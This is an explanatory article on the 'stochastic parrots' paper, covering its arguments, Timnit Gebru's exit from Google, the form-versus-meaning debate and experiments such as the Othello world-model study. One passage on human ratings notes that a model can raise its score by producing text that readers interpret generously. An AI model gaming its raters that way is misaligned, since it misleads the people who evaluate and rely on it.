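# The "stochastic parrots" claim about language models and its reception

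## The 2021 paper and the dispute at Google

"Stochastic parrot" is a name for a language model, a system trained to predict pieces of text from the text around them. "Stochastic" means random according to a probability distribution, and "parrot" suggests a speaker that repeats words without knowing what they mean. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) introduced the name in a survey of the costs and risks of building ever larger language models. Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote the paper with Timnit Gebru and other colleagues. Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team until December 2020, when her job there ended in a dispute over the paper. People now use the phrase to express a low opinion of what language models can do, although most of the paper is about electricity, training data, research priorities and accountability.

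### How a language model produces text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Suppose the prompt is "The ferry leaves at" and only three tokens have any real chance: "noon" with probability 0.5, "dawn" with 0.3 and "six" with 0.2. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1. A draw below 0.5 gives "noon", a draw from 0.5 to 0.8 gives "dawn", and anything higher gives "six". If the draw is 0.63, the program adds "dawn" to the prompt, runs the model again on the longer text, and continues one token at a time. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can produce different text each time.

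The probabilities come from training. Engineers feed the model a very large body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. Some models learn to fill gaps in a text instead, and Bender and colleagues count both kinds as language models. They trace the idea to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s. For decades, such models based each prediction on only a few preceding words. The Transformer, a design Google researchers introduced in 2017, can use much longer passages, so its output can stay on topic for paragraphs. Transformer models kept improving as developers made them bigger.

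Google's BERT, which the company was using in its search engine by 2020, had 340 million parameters and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 570 gigabytes, and Google's Switch-C had 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 745 gigabytes. From BERT to Switch-C, the parameter count rose about 4,600-fold and the amount of text about 47-fold, in roughly two years. The paper, published in March 2021, is about these models. None of the three had gone through the post-training, such as further training on human ratings, that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and ChatGPT was not released until twenty months after the paper.

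### The case against ever larger models

Bender and colleagues put environmental harm first. Their main figure comes from a 2019 study by Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum, who estimated that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. The procedure was an extreme case because it included a neural architecture search, an automated trial of thousands of candidate designs. Strubell's team estimated that one ordinary training run of BERT used roughly as much energy as a flight across the United States. They also estimated that using such a search to gain 0.1 points on BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, cost about $150,000 in computing. Bender and colleagues cared at least as much about who would be harmed. They asked whether people in the Maldives, which the sea may cover by 2100, should bear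 the climate effects of ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi, the language of those islands.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argued that a data set scraped from the whole web does not necessarily represent everyone. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text by following links posted on Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of US Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Women and girls made up between 8.8% and 15% of Wikipedia's contributors. Filtering then narrowed the sample further. For GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to keep web pages that resembled GPT-2's data, so the preferences of Reddit users influenced that model's data too. The corpus used to train Switch-C excluded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them sexual, and so probably lost many pages on which gay and transgender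 people write about their own lives.

The Reddit percentage is weaker evidence than it looks because it measures who posted links, not who wrote the linked pages. Studies of the data and the models are stronger evidence. One group of researchers found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites in GPT-2's training data, and 63,000 from banned Reddit forums. Another found that BERT associated mentions of disabled people with more negative words. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also warns that a model nobody retrains keeps the vocabulary of the year its data ends, while social movements such as Black Lives Matter work partly by changing how people talk.

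Nobody can repair such faults without knowing what is in the data. Bender and colleagues use the term "documentation debt" for data sets that nobody documented during collection and that are now too large to document. They recommend budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much text as that budget covers.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also criticized how researchers spent their time. About 26% of the papers that Bender and colleagues sampled from three leading language-technology conferences since 2018 cited BERT, and much of the field was measuring how well BERT and its relatives scored on tests of language understanding. Bender and colleagues thought the scores were misleading. Earlier studies had removed accidental cues from the test questions and found that models often relied on them. The paper added a theoretical reason, that text alone gives a model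 no access to meaning, and this claim later made the phrase "stochastic parrots" famous. Bender and colleagues argued that the effort spent on raising test scores took effort away from building small, well-chosen data sets and from working on the many languages that have little text online.

Their last argument is that readers assume fluent text comes from someone who means it and can answer for it, but with a language model there may be no such person. In 2017 Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. That error was in one short phrase, and the authors reasoned that such errors would be harder to notice in the paragraphs of fluent text that larger models produce. They also cited a study in which researchers got GPT-3 to write as a conspiracy theorist. An extremist group could use the same technique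 to fill a recruitment forum with imaginary members. Biased output may also end up on the web, where developers collect it to train the next model.

The authors asked developers to weigh financial cost and environmental impact before starting a project, to report energy use, and to consult the people a system might harm, but they did not ask for a ban. They recommended "pre-mortems", exercises in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to the causes. They also raised the possibility of watermarking synthetic text so that software could detect it, and said that systems that convincingly imitate humans need the most care.

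### Gebru's departure from Google

Most of this restated earlier research, and Margaret Mitchell, a co-author who led the ethical AI team with Gebru, expected people to find the paper boring. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) gives the fullest account of what happened. In September 2020, Gebru wrote to Bender to ask whether she had published anything on the ethics of large language models. Bender had not, so they decided to write a paper together, with a graduate student and four more people from Google, including Mitchell. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, knew about the draft and told Gebru that he would learn from reading it. According to Vice, Gebru submitted the draft for internal review on 7 October and received approval a day later.

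In late November an executive, Megan Kacholia, ordered Gebru to retract the paper or remove her name and those of several team members by the day after Thanksgiving. Gebru's manager had a document listing the objections but was only allowed to read it aloud to her. According to Gebru's recollection and her notes from the time, the document contained no specific edits, and the unnamed reviewers thought the paper was too bleak and maintained that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems.

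Gebru replied with six pages of questions. On 1 December, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for later work. Otherwise, she would leave once she had had time to settle her team. The same day, she wrote to an internal mailing list for women, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and telling colleagues to stop writing diversity documents. The next day, Kacholia rejected the conditions, wrote that Gebru's employment should end "faster than your email reflects", and called parts of the mailing-list message inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager.

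Dean gave the company's side in an email to staff, which Platformer printed in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before its deadline, and that Google required two weeks for review. He also wrote that the paper "ignored too much relevant research", especially newer work on making large models more efficient and less biased. He said of Gebru's departure, "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google." Gebru told NPR (2020) that she "obviously didn't" resign.

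Gebru's offer to resign was conditional and left the date for later. Google rejected the conditions, chose an earlier date and cited a different email as part of the reason, which is much closer to a dismissal than to accepting a resignation. Dean's scholarly objections had some basis but hardly explain the order to retract, since missing citations normally lead to a revision. MIT Technology Review, which obtained the draft for *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), counted 128 references and found that the authors did mention work on smaller models and on measuring bias, though they judged that work insufficient. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. It remains unclear who at Google wanted the paper stopped and why. The company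 told Simonite that managers withheld details of the feedback partly because they feared Gebru would circulate them.

Within two days more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people had signed a letter of protest. Mitchell then ran a script to collect notes about alleged discrimination from her work email, and Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. In a statement to Axios, printed in *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), the company accused her of taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity.

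The dispute left traces in the published paper. Its fourth author is "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", and the acknowledgements mention seven authors, some of whom removed their names because their employer required it. In her slides for a 2022 talk on the paper, Bender restored the names, listing Mitchell, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson as co-authors.

### Two early replies

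*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), published in April 2021, a month after the conference, put numbers to Dean's point about energy by recalculating the 284-tonne estimate. Dean co-wrote it with colleagues who included the people who had run the architecture search, so the group had both an interest in the answer and the only complete records. Strubell's team had assumed that every trial in the search used a full-size model. The searchers had actually used a smaller network, which needed 2.3 times less computation per step, and fed it batches of text an eighth of the size. Correcting for this reduces the estimate for an average American data centre to 15.2 tonnes, so the original was 18.7 times too high. The search ran on Google's own chips in its own data centre, which lowered the real figure to 3.2 tonnes. That is 88 times below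 the original estimate and about three passengers' share of the emissions from a return flight between San Francisco and New York.

The most striking number Bender's group cited was wrong, but they could not have cited a correction that did not yet exist, and Patterson and colleagues admitted that the details anyone would have needed were scattered around the original publication. The same recalculation strengthened the broader worry about emissions, because it put the training of GPT-3 at 552 tonnes, nearly twice the discredited figure and equal to the yearly emissions of about 110 average people. All these numbers describe hardware and models from before 2021. They also leave out the energy for answering users' queries, work that made up 80 to 90% of computing by industry estimates of the time. In a follow-up, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*,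 Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) predicted that total training emissions would fall if the whole field adopted the best available practices.

Yoav Goldberg, a researcher in natural language processing, agreed with most of the paper and urged people to read it, but he objected to the question in its subtitle, "Can Language Models Be Too Big?" In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), he argued that none of the dangers depends on size. A small model can also learn from bad data, produce slurs and waste electricity, and people who hear only about large models may conclude that small ones are safe. Emissions data support his point about electricity. Training Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, caused 96 tonnes of emissions, while training the Switch Transformer, with 1.5 trillion, caused 72, because the Switch Transformer uses only a tiny fraction of its parameters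 on each token.

He overstated the rest. The documentation argument does depend on the size of the data set, since a team can describe a thousand documents far more easily than a billion. Bender and colleagues also cited an experiment in which larger models revealed personal information from their training data more readily than smaller ones, which is a direct danger of model size.

Goldberg's other criticism was political. He read the paper as demanding models that reflect the world as its authors would like it to be, and he thought a model of language as people really use it, including slurs, was at least as legitimate. Readers replied under his essay that the paper described what could go wrong and did not prescribe how every model should behave. One added that web text is a poor record of how people use language, and that a model may exaggerate any skew in it. These are fair answers,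 but they do not refute his best example, in which a model that has never seen a slur cannot help a moderator find one.

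## The argument that models have form but not meaning

### Five assertions in one passage

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes at the end of a short passage about why people find machine-written text meaningful. In that passage, Bender and colleagues make five assertions about language models:

1. A model works by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it observed in training.
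2. Its text does not rest on any model of the world.
3. Its text does not rest on any model of what the reader knows or thinks.
4. It has no communicative intent, which means it is not trying to convey anything to anyone.
5. It combines words by probability, "without any reference to meaning".

Any of these could be false while others are true. A weather simulation contains a detailed model of the atmosphere but has no intent to communicate. Likewise, a world model inside a language model would not show that the language model intends to communicate.

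The description of models as stitching text together is the least precise part. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* (2026), a post that separates seven claims people make under the label, argues that the wording fits older models, which relied on counts of short word sequences. A Transformer doesn't store such counts, and it can continue passages unlike anything in its training data. Models do sometimes repeat training text word for word, but they don't work by looking up stored sequences.

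"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also explains why readers see meaning anyway. In conversation, people rely on shared knowledge and guess what the other person believes and wants. They do the same with a stranger's writing, forming a partial picture of whoever wrote it. The paper argues that if a language model produced the text, there is nobody behind that picture, so coherence is "in the eye of the beholder". Its example is GPT-3's question-and-answer biography of the leader of the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary force. The biography gives years and military posts in order, and reads as if someone had looked them up.

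This explains how a reader could be fooled, but readers do the same interpretive work on text that people wrote, so their effort can't show that the model contributed no meaning. A footnote proposes testing for communicative intent by asking whether the system, or the organization running it, is accountable for the truth of its text. That seems to measure something other than intent, since a company could accept legal responsibility for its chatbot's answers without changing anything in the model.

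Bender and colleagues argued that language models have no intent and no model of the world or the reader, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. In *Stochastic Parrots: A Close Reading* (2026), the artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio noted the easy rebuttal that much of the web consists of people sharing thoughts with others. He still defended the claim, arguing that the data preserve the wording of such exchanges but lose the intent behind them. He compared the model to a dog that goes to church but cannot be Catholic. His defence works only if a learner cannot recover the intent from the wording, which Bender had argued a year before the parrots paper.

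### Meaning as a link between words and intentions

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. (NLU stands for natural language understanding, and Alexander Koller is a computational linguist at Saarland University.) They define meaning as a relation between forms and communicative intents. If E is the set of expressions and I is the set of intents, then meaning is a set of pairs

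M ⊆ E × I,

where a pair (e, i) belongs to M if a speaker can use expression e to convey intent i. "It's cold in here" might pair with the intent to report the temperature and also with the intent to get someone to close a window. To understand an expression is to recover i from e.

To work out what a speaker intends, listeners start from an expression's conventional meaning, the part that stays constant wherever people use it, and then draw on the situation and guesses about the speaker. Bender and Koller borrow an example from the psychologist Herbert Clark, in which a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon" for the camera. The listener has to infer that this means slipping a hand inside a coat, because the conventional meaning of the words doesn't include that gesture.

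Intents are about something outside language, such as a physical object, a bank account or a world the speaker imagines. A system that learns only to predict strings receives many expressions but never the intents behind them. Bender and Koller concluded that it cannot learn how the two are related, however much text it receives. They added that children don't learn language from form alone either. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German from it, and toddlers learn words best when an adult names something they are both looking at.

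### The octopus

Their best-known argument is a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies very accurately. It has never seen the islands or anything on them.

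The octopus then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because a reply only has to fit the conversation. Next, A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out. The octopus does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it cannot build one. It has noticed that B tended to reply "Cool idea, great job!" to similar messages, and sends that. A is satisfied only because A assumes a person meant it. Then a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to offer. When Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into GPT-2, it generated the response "You're not going to get away with this!"

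In *ChatGP-why*, a set of lecture slides, Bender (2023) replaced the octopus with the listener, who tries to learn Thai with unlimited time in the National Library of Thailand. Someone has removed every picture and every word that is not Thai. The listener could find patterns and guess which ones were grammatical endings. The listener could also look for a translation of a familiar book, but that would use knowledge from outside the library. Bender argued that only strategies that rely on such outside knowledge work.

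The octopus story combines a definition with a prediction that a system trained only on form will eventually reveal that it does not understand. Bender and Koller supported the prediction by arguing that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many replies. This is the weakest step, because a learner that has found general rules does not need to memorize each case. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that predicting text well enough requires understanding it. The octopus also learns from two islanders' small talk, which contains much less about bears than the web does.

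The definition is harder to refute, perhaps too hard. Bender and Koller discussed translation systems that learn from separate text in two languages, with no examples of translated sentences. They admitted that if such systems matched ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but then suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding. Someone who gives that answer every time can keep the thesis whatever a model does, but the thesis then no longer predicts what models will be unable to do.

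### High scores without understanding

The experimental support came from studies of BERT. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao examined its surprisingly good score on a test of reasoning about arguments. They suspected that certain words hinted at the correct answers. If "not" appears more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, for example, a model can do well by preferring answers that contain it, without following the argument. Niven and Kao added versions of the questions with one part negated, so that these words occurred equally often with right and wrong answers. BERT's accuracy fell to the level of random guessing.

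Another team, led by Tom McCoy, found that BERT had a similar weakness on a test of whether one sentence implies another. It relied heavily on shared words, a shortcut by which "The judge followed the lawyer" would imply "The lawyer followed the judge". On questions designed so that such shortcuts give the wrong answer, BERT did significantly worse than chance.

These are good reasons to distrust BERT's original scores. Bender and colleagues went further, writing that such experiments show "no actual language understanding is taking place" in these systems. The experiments can't establish that, because they show only how particular models passed particular tests, and a later model could pass the corrected versions. The claim that no model could learn meaning from text depends on the theoretical argument.

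### Does meaning require contact with things?

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Piantadosi, a psychologist, and Hill, a researcher at DeepMind, questioned the idea that words get their meaning from the things they refer to. "Justice" has no object that anyone could point at, and people understand "aphid-sized accordion" although none exists. They argued that even the meaning of "postage stamp" lies mostly in how the concept relates to others such as payment, letter and delivery. A country could issue stamps made of clear glass, or too small to see, and they would still be stamps, because people would pay for them and attach them to letters to get the letters delivered. Philosophers call these relations the concept's conceptual role.

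Text contains evidence of these relations because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill compared inferring the relations from text to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. In their view, the octopus knows part of what "coconut" means but not other parts, such as what a coconut looks like. Similarly, people who had never heard of H₂O knew only part of what "water" means.

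Their examples weaken the octopus story more than Bender and Koller's definition. The definition already covers an imaginary accordion, because a speaker can have intentions about one. But in the story, Bender and Koller treat the octopus's inability to pick out a coconut as proof that it has learned no meaning, when picking out coconuts is only one part of knowing the word.

The best reply is that at least some words have to be connected to the world, not just to other words. A learner might know that stamps go on letters and that letters get delivered without knowing what any of these words refer to. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even theories that explain meaning through inference need some sentences, such as "this is a cat", to link what a speaker sees to what the speaker says. The reply shows that a text-only learner is missing something, but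 the learner may still have learned some meaning. Bender and Koller themselves wrote that BERT "has probably learned something about meaning", though they called what it learned an incomplete reflection of meaning. Piantadosi and Hill would call it part of meaning, so much of this disagreement is about what counts as meaning.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accepted that reference matters but denied that every speaker needs direct contact with what a word refers to. They drew on externalism, the view that a word's reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, such as the history of its use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, illustrates this with the mathematician Peano and the Andromeda galaxy. People can refer to both without having seen them, because they belong to a community that has long used the names. A model's training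 text also comes from such a community, and Mandelkern and Linzen argued that this may be enough for the model's words to refer.

Saul Kripke, the philosopher most associated with this account of names, thought, however, that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person it came from. If models have no intentions, they may not be able to borrow reference in this way. And even if the octopus's "coconut" does refer to coconuts, the octopus still can't build the catapult. Mandelkern and Linzen make a strong case that a model's words can be about something, but reference alone doesn't amount to understanding. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that in a 2022 survey, about half of those working on language technology agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

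### What a perfect learner could get from text

Programming languages make the question more precise, because a program has a definite result. Bender and Koller imagined training a model on all the Java code on GitHub without showing it what the programs do. They thought it absurd to expect the model to run a program correctly. Critics answered that the code includes unit tests, short checks that state what a piece of code should return. For example, a line asserting that `square(3)` equals 9 gives some information about what `square` does. Bender and Koller conceded that such lines provide partial grounding, but only if the developer had equipped the model to recognize them.

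*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) examines how much an ideal learner could learn from such statements. (Goldberg also wrote the criticism of the parrots paper's subtitle.) The learner can ask any finite number of questions about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. It always gets the right answer, and its computing time is unlimited. It must then represent each expression so that a program can tell, without further questions, whether any two are equal in any context where both make sense.

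They proved that this is always possible if the language is "strongly transparent", meaning that an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. In plain arithmetic, for example, 2 + 6 is 8 in every context. The learner checks all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one that equals 2 + 6, then records that string's position. If "8" is the first match for 2 + 6, it is also the first match for 5 + 3, so the learner records the same position for both. It records different positions for expressions with different values.

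Variables break this condition because the value of x + 6 is 8 after x = 2 and 9 after x = 3. Merrill and colleagues wrote a family of small Python programs that no learner of this kind can master. Each program checks whether a number n is less than M, where n varies from program to program and M is a fixed whole number or infinity, unknown to the learner. Suppose the learner has tested every n up to a million and the answer was always "true". M could still be infinite, or it could be 1,000,001. Testing larger numbers leaves the same uncertainty, so no finite set of questions can show that M is infinite.

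The proof shows that learning can fail when values depend on context, not that it always does. It also sets a very high standard, because the learner has to be right in every case. Someone who could run these programs but not look up M would be stuck too, since running them gives the same answers. The difficulty in this example comes from finite evidence, and contact with the world would not necessarily remove it. The positive result is also limited, because a learner can find out that 2 + 6 and 5 + 3 are equal without connecting either to eight of anything.

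*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), a follow-up, found a similar pattern in real models. Models trained only on expressions from a strongly transparent logic language learned to compare and evaluate them consistently. When the researchers removed the transparency and changed nothing else, performance dropped substantially. Merrill and colleagues expected human language to be, if anything, harder than code, because what people mean also depends on circumstances outside the text.

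### Models trained on more than text

Bender and Koller explicitly limited their argument to systems that learn from form alone. They wrote that a system might learn some aspects of meaning from reading tests that specify how pieces of text relate, from text paired with photographs, or from conversations that record whether the speaker was understood.

*polly wants a better argument*, an essay critical of the phrase, argues that the premise that models learn only from text was out of date from the start. Researchers had been training systems on images and captions together since 2015, and OpenAI announced CLIP, which learns from paired images and text, two months before the parrots paper appeared. This limits the scope of the argument about form and meaning but doesn't refute it for BERT or GPT-3, which learned from text alone.

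The argument's narrowness matters more now that developers train leading models on images, human ratings and tasks with checkable answers. Images supply some of what the octopus lacked, at least for visible things. Checkable tasks fit the argument's own terms even better. Bender and Koller defined the meaning of a Java program as the way it turns inputs into outputs. If developers run a model's code and reward the model when the output is right, they are training it on evidence of meaning in that sense.

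Human ratings are harder to judge. They carry some information about intent, because a rater's preference for one answer over another partly reflects what the person asking wanted. But raters reward whatever seems good to them, so a model can also raise its score by producing text that readers will interpret generously, which is why the octopus's reply "Cool idea, great job!" was accepted.

The journalist Kelsey Piper argued for a sharp break between base models and chatbots in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026). She asked the base version of GPT-2, which has had no post-training, who was president in 1880. It continued her sentence with an invented politician, "the first president ever to resign under fire". When she added an instruction to answer in iambic pentameter, GPT-2 treated the instruction as more text to continue. Chatbots behave differently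 because of post-training, and Piper concluded that almost all of their intelligent behaviour comes from it.

Piper probably gave post-training too much credit. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and she admitted that the version on her laptop was very weak. GPT-3 had no such post-training either, yet it kept up the question-and-answer format in the Wagner example. One reader objected that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage, and that later training only shifts the probabilities. That is a fair description of how the models produce text, but the shift matters because a token's probability now also reflects what raters liked and what passed the checks, not only how likely it was to come next in the training text. Piper is right that "trained only on form" no longer describes these systems.

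Bender has kept applying the argument to language models. In a lecture at Harvey Mudd College, covered in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". Her own thought experiment suggests otherwise, because the octopus predicts B's replies accurately by learning real patterns, so its success isn't luck even if it understands nothing.

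Salvaggio defended the passage more carefully, as a description of current systems. He wrote that a chatbot produces text because someone prompts it, and that any intent belongs to the company that built it. He also considered a model that checks live data to see whether a train has left. In his view, this makes the model more useful but changes little about meaning, because the data reach it as more text. But a person who reads a departures board also learns about the train from text. If the model's answer changes when the train leaves, its text depends on the state of the world in at least that respect.

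He found it hardest to accept that the text is not based on any model of the reader, because an industry adjusts these systems to suit an imagined reader. Human ratings give a model evidence of what readers want, but researchers would need to experiment on its internal workings to find out whether it uses that evidence to represent those readers.

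## Experiments that test the claim

Experiments can test three of the five assertions: that language models stitch together sequences from their training data, that they have no model of the world, and that they have no model of the reader. Whether a model has communicative intent, or refers to meaning, depends largely on how one defines those terms, and the experiments below do not settle either question.

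### Copying and recombining

"Parrot" suggests repetition, which researchers can measure by searching the training data for the text a model produces. Tom McCoy and colleagues did this in *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (2021). GPT-2 occasionally copied passages of more than 1,000 words, but mostly it did not copy. The overall structure of model-written sentences was at least as new as that of human-written ones. GPT-2's new sentences were usually grammatical, but fairly often they contradicted themselves or made no sense, much as one would expect from a system that had learned form without meaning.

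William Merrill, Noah Smith and Yanai Elazar ran a larger search in *Evaluating n-gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024), using Pythia, a family of models with public training data. Sequences of more than four tokens were new less often in the models' text than in human writing, and less often in text from larger models than from smaller ones. By this measure, models reuse their training data more than people reuse what they have read, but they don't only repeat it.

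However, new text is weak evidence against the parrots paper. A program that picks each word using only counts of which words followed the previous two will also write sentences that nobody has written before. New sentences show that a model doesn't only repeat its training text, but the paper's claim was about recombination, "haphazardly stitching together" familiar pieces. A useful test has to measure whether a model can combine pieces in new ways that also meet some requirement.

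Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argued that large models must be able to combine skills in ways that did not appear in their training text. They treated each short piece of text as requiring a few randomly chosen basic skills, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. They used the measured rate at which prediction error falls as models grow to derive that competence at combinations of skills should improve almost as fast as competence at single skills. There are far more combinations than pieces of training text, so a model that handles even 10% of the combinations must handle some it never saw. The derivation assumes that skills combine at random and that a model's prediction errors closely track its mistakes on comprehension questions. It also doesn't explain how a model combines skills, as *What do Language Models Learn and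 When?* (2026) points out.

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, turned the idea into a test. They drew k skills and a topic at random and asked a chatbot for a short text on the topic that used all of the skills. One request was for three sentences about duelling that showed self-serving bias, a metaphor, a statistical syllogism and some everyday physics. GPT-4 produced a duellist's boast that victory was as certain as a falling object's reaching the ground, and that only uneven ground could explain a defeat. (It used four sentences, and fixed this when asked to check.)

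The number of combinations grows very quickly. With 1,000 skills taken five at a time, it is

(1000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 8.25 trillion.

Yu and colleagues estimate that RedPajama, a public training corpus, contains at most 50 billion sentences. If each sentence showed one set of five skills, the corpus would cover less than 1% of the possible sets.

The actual test was smaller, though. It had 101 skills and 100 topics, which gives about 7.9 billion combinations of five skills and a topic, fewer than the sentences in the corpus. Counting alone therefore proves nothing here, and Yu and colleagues had to estimate how often the combinations occur. After they removed the 17 most common skills, the average skill appeared in at most 1.44% of sentences and the average topic in at most 0.22%. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of training examples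 per combination is at most

0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50 billion ≈ 0.07,

so no more than about 7% of the combinations appear in the corpus. GPT-4 earned full marks on 36% of five-skill combinations in the standard version. In the harshest version, which left out the common skills and gave no credit for a skill the text mentioned by name, it earned full marks on 12%. Even if those successes included every combination in the corpus, 5 of the 12 percentage points would still be new.

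The margin for five skills is thin. Yu and colleagues checked independence only for pairs of skills, and the five-skill result would disappear if skills clustered in real text enough to double the estimated share of combinations in the corpus. The margin for six skills is much safer, because GPT-4 succeeded on 8% of combinations while the corpus would contain about 0.1%. But the harshest version of the test used only part of an original set of 100 combinations, so GPT-4's success rates represent a handful of texts. Each score was also the best of three attempts, GPT-4 graded the texts, and RedPajama substituted for GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not published.

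A follow-up, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), fine-tuned a much weaker model, the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, on good texts that combined up to three skills. The model then got better at combining four and five skills, and at combining skills left out of the fine-tuning, so it had apparently learned something about combining skills in general. Together these results make "haphazardly" hard to defend, even for models of 2023. They don't show that a model does anything other than recombine, and it is not obvious what result would show that, since human writers also work with familiar words and devices.

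### A board inside the model

The best-known experiment on the assertion that language models have no model of the world uses a very small world, the board of the game Othello. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Working out which moves are legal therefore requires knowing the current colours of the discs on the board.

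In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small Transformer on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of tokens naming the squares played. The training data did not describe the board, the rules or which squares were next to each other. On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorization, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it (about a quarter of the total), and trained another copy on the rest. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

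They next looked for a representation of the board in the network's internal activity. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from that activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

A probe can find information that a model never uses, so Li and colleagues also tested whether the model used its internal board. Partway through a game, they changed the model's internal activity until the probe reported a different colour for one disc, then let the model continue. Its predictions then fit the edited position rather than the moves it had received, as expected if the model used this board. Across 1,000 edits, the model's list of legal moves contained an average of 0.12 errors when checked against the edited board, compared with 2.68 when the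 activity was left unchanged. The method worked just as well on positions that no legal game can reach, which could not have appeared in the model's training data.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler way to read the board from the network. The network encodes discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player whose turn it is, not as black or white, and with those labels the simplest kind of probe reached 99.6% accuracy. They also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves before the full board, so it probably uses shortcuts as well as the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy.

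The Othello model is in a similar position to Bender and Koller's octopus, which intercepts messages about islands it has never seen. Training on prediction alone was enough for the model to recover the layout of a board it had never seen. But a list of moves completely determines an Othello position, whereas the islanders' small talk contains little information about the islands. The experiment refutes the general claim that next-token training cannot produce a model of anything beyond the text, but it doesn't show how much of the world a chatbot models.

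### Good predictions from bad maps

Legal moves are also weaker evidence than they look. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, imagined a version of Connect 4 with columns 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the game, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are almost never full.

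For a more realistic test, the researchers trained Transformers on turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections. One model learned from shortest routes, and 97% of the routes it generated were the shortest possible. The researchers then compared pairs of routes that had reached the same intersection and were headed for the same destination. A model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. The shortest-route model scored 0.10 out of 1 on this test, and a model trained on random walks scored 0.50. When the researchers replaced 1% of turns with the legal turn the shortest-route model rated least likely, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 6%. The map they reconstructed from the random-walk model's output had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets.

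Vafa and colleagues also ran their tests on Othello. The model trained on random games did well, but one trained on championship games did badly. They also gave chatbots seating puzzles with three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 for consistency between sets of clues that allowed the same arrangements. Niven and Kao had found a similar gap between score and ability in BERT.

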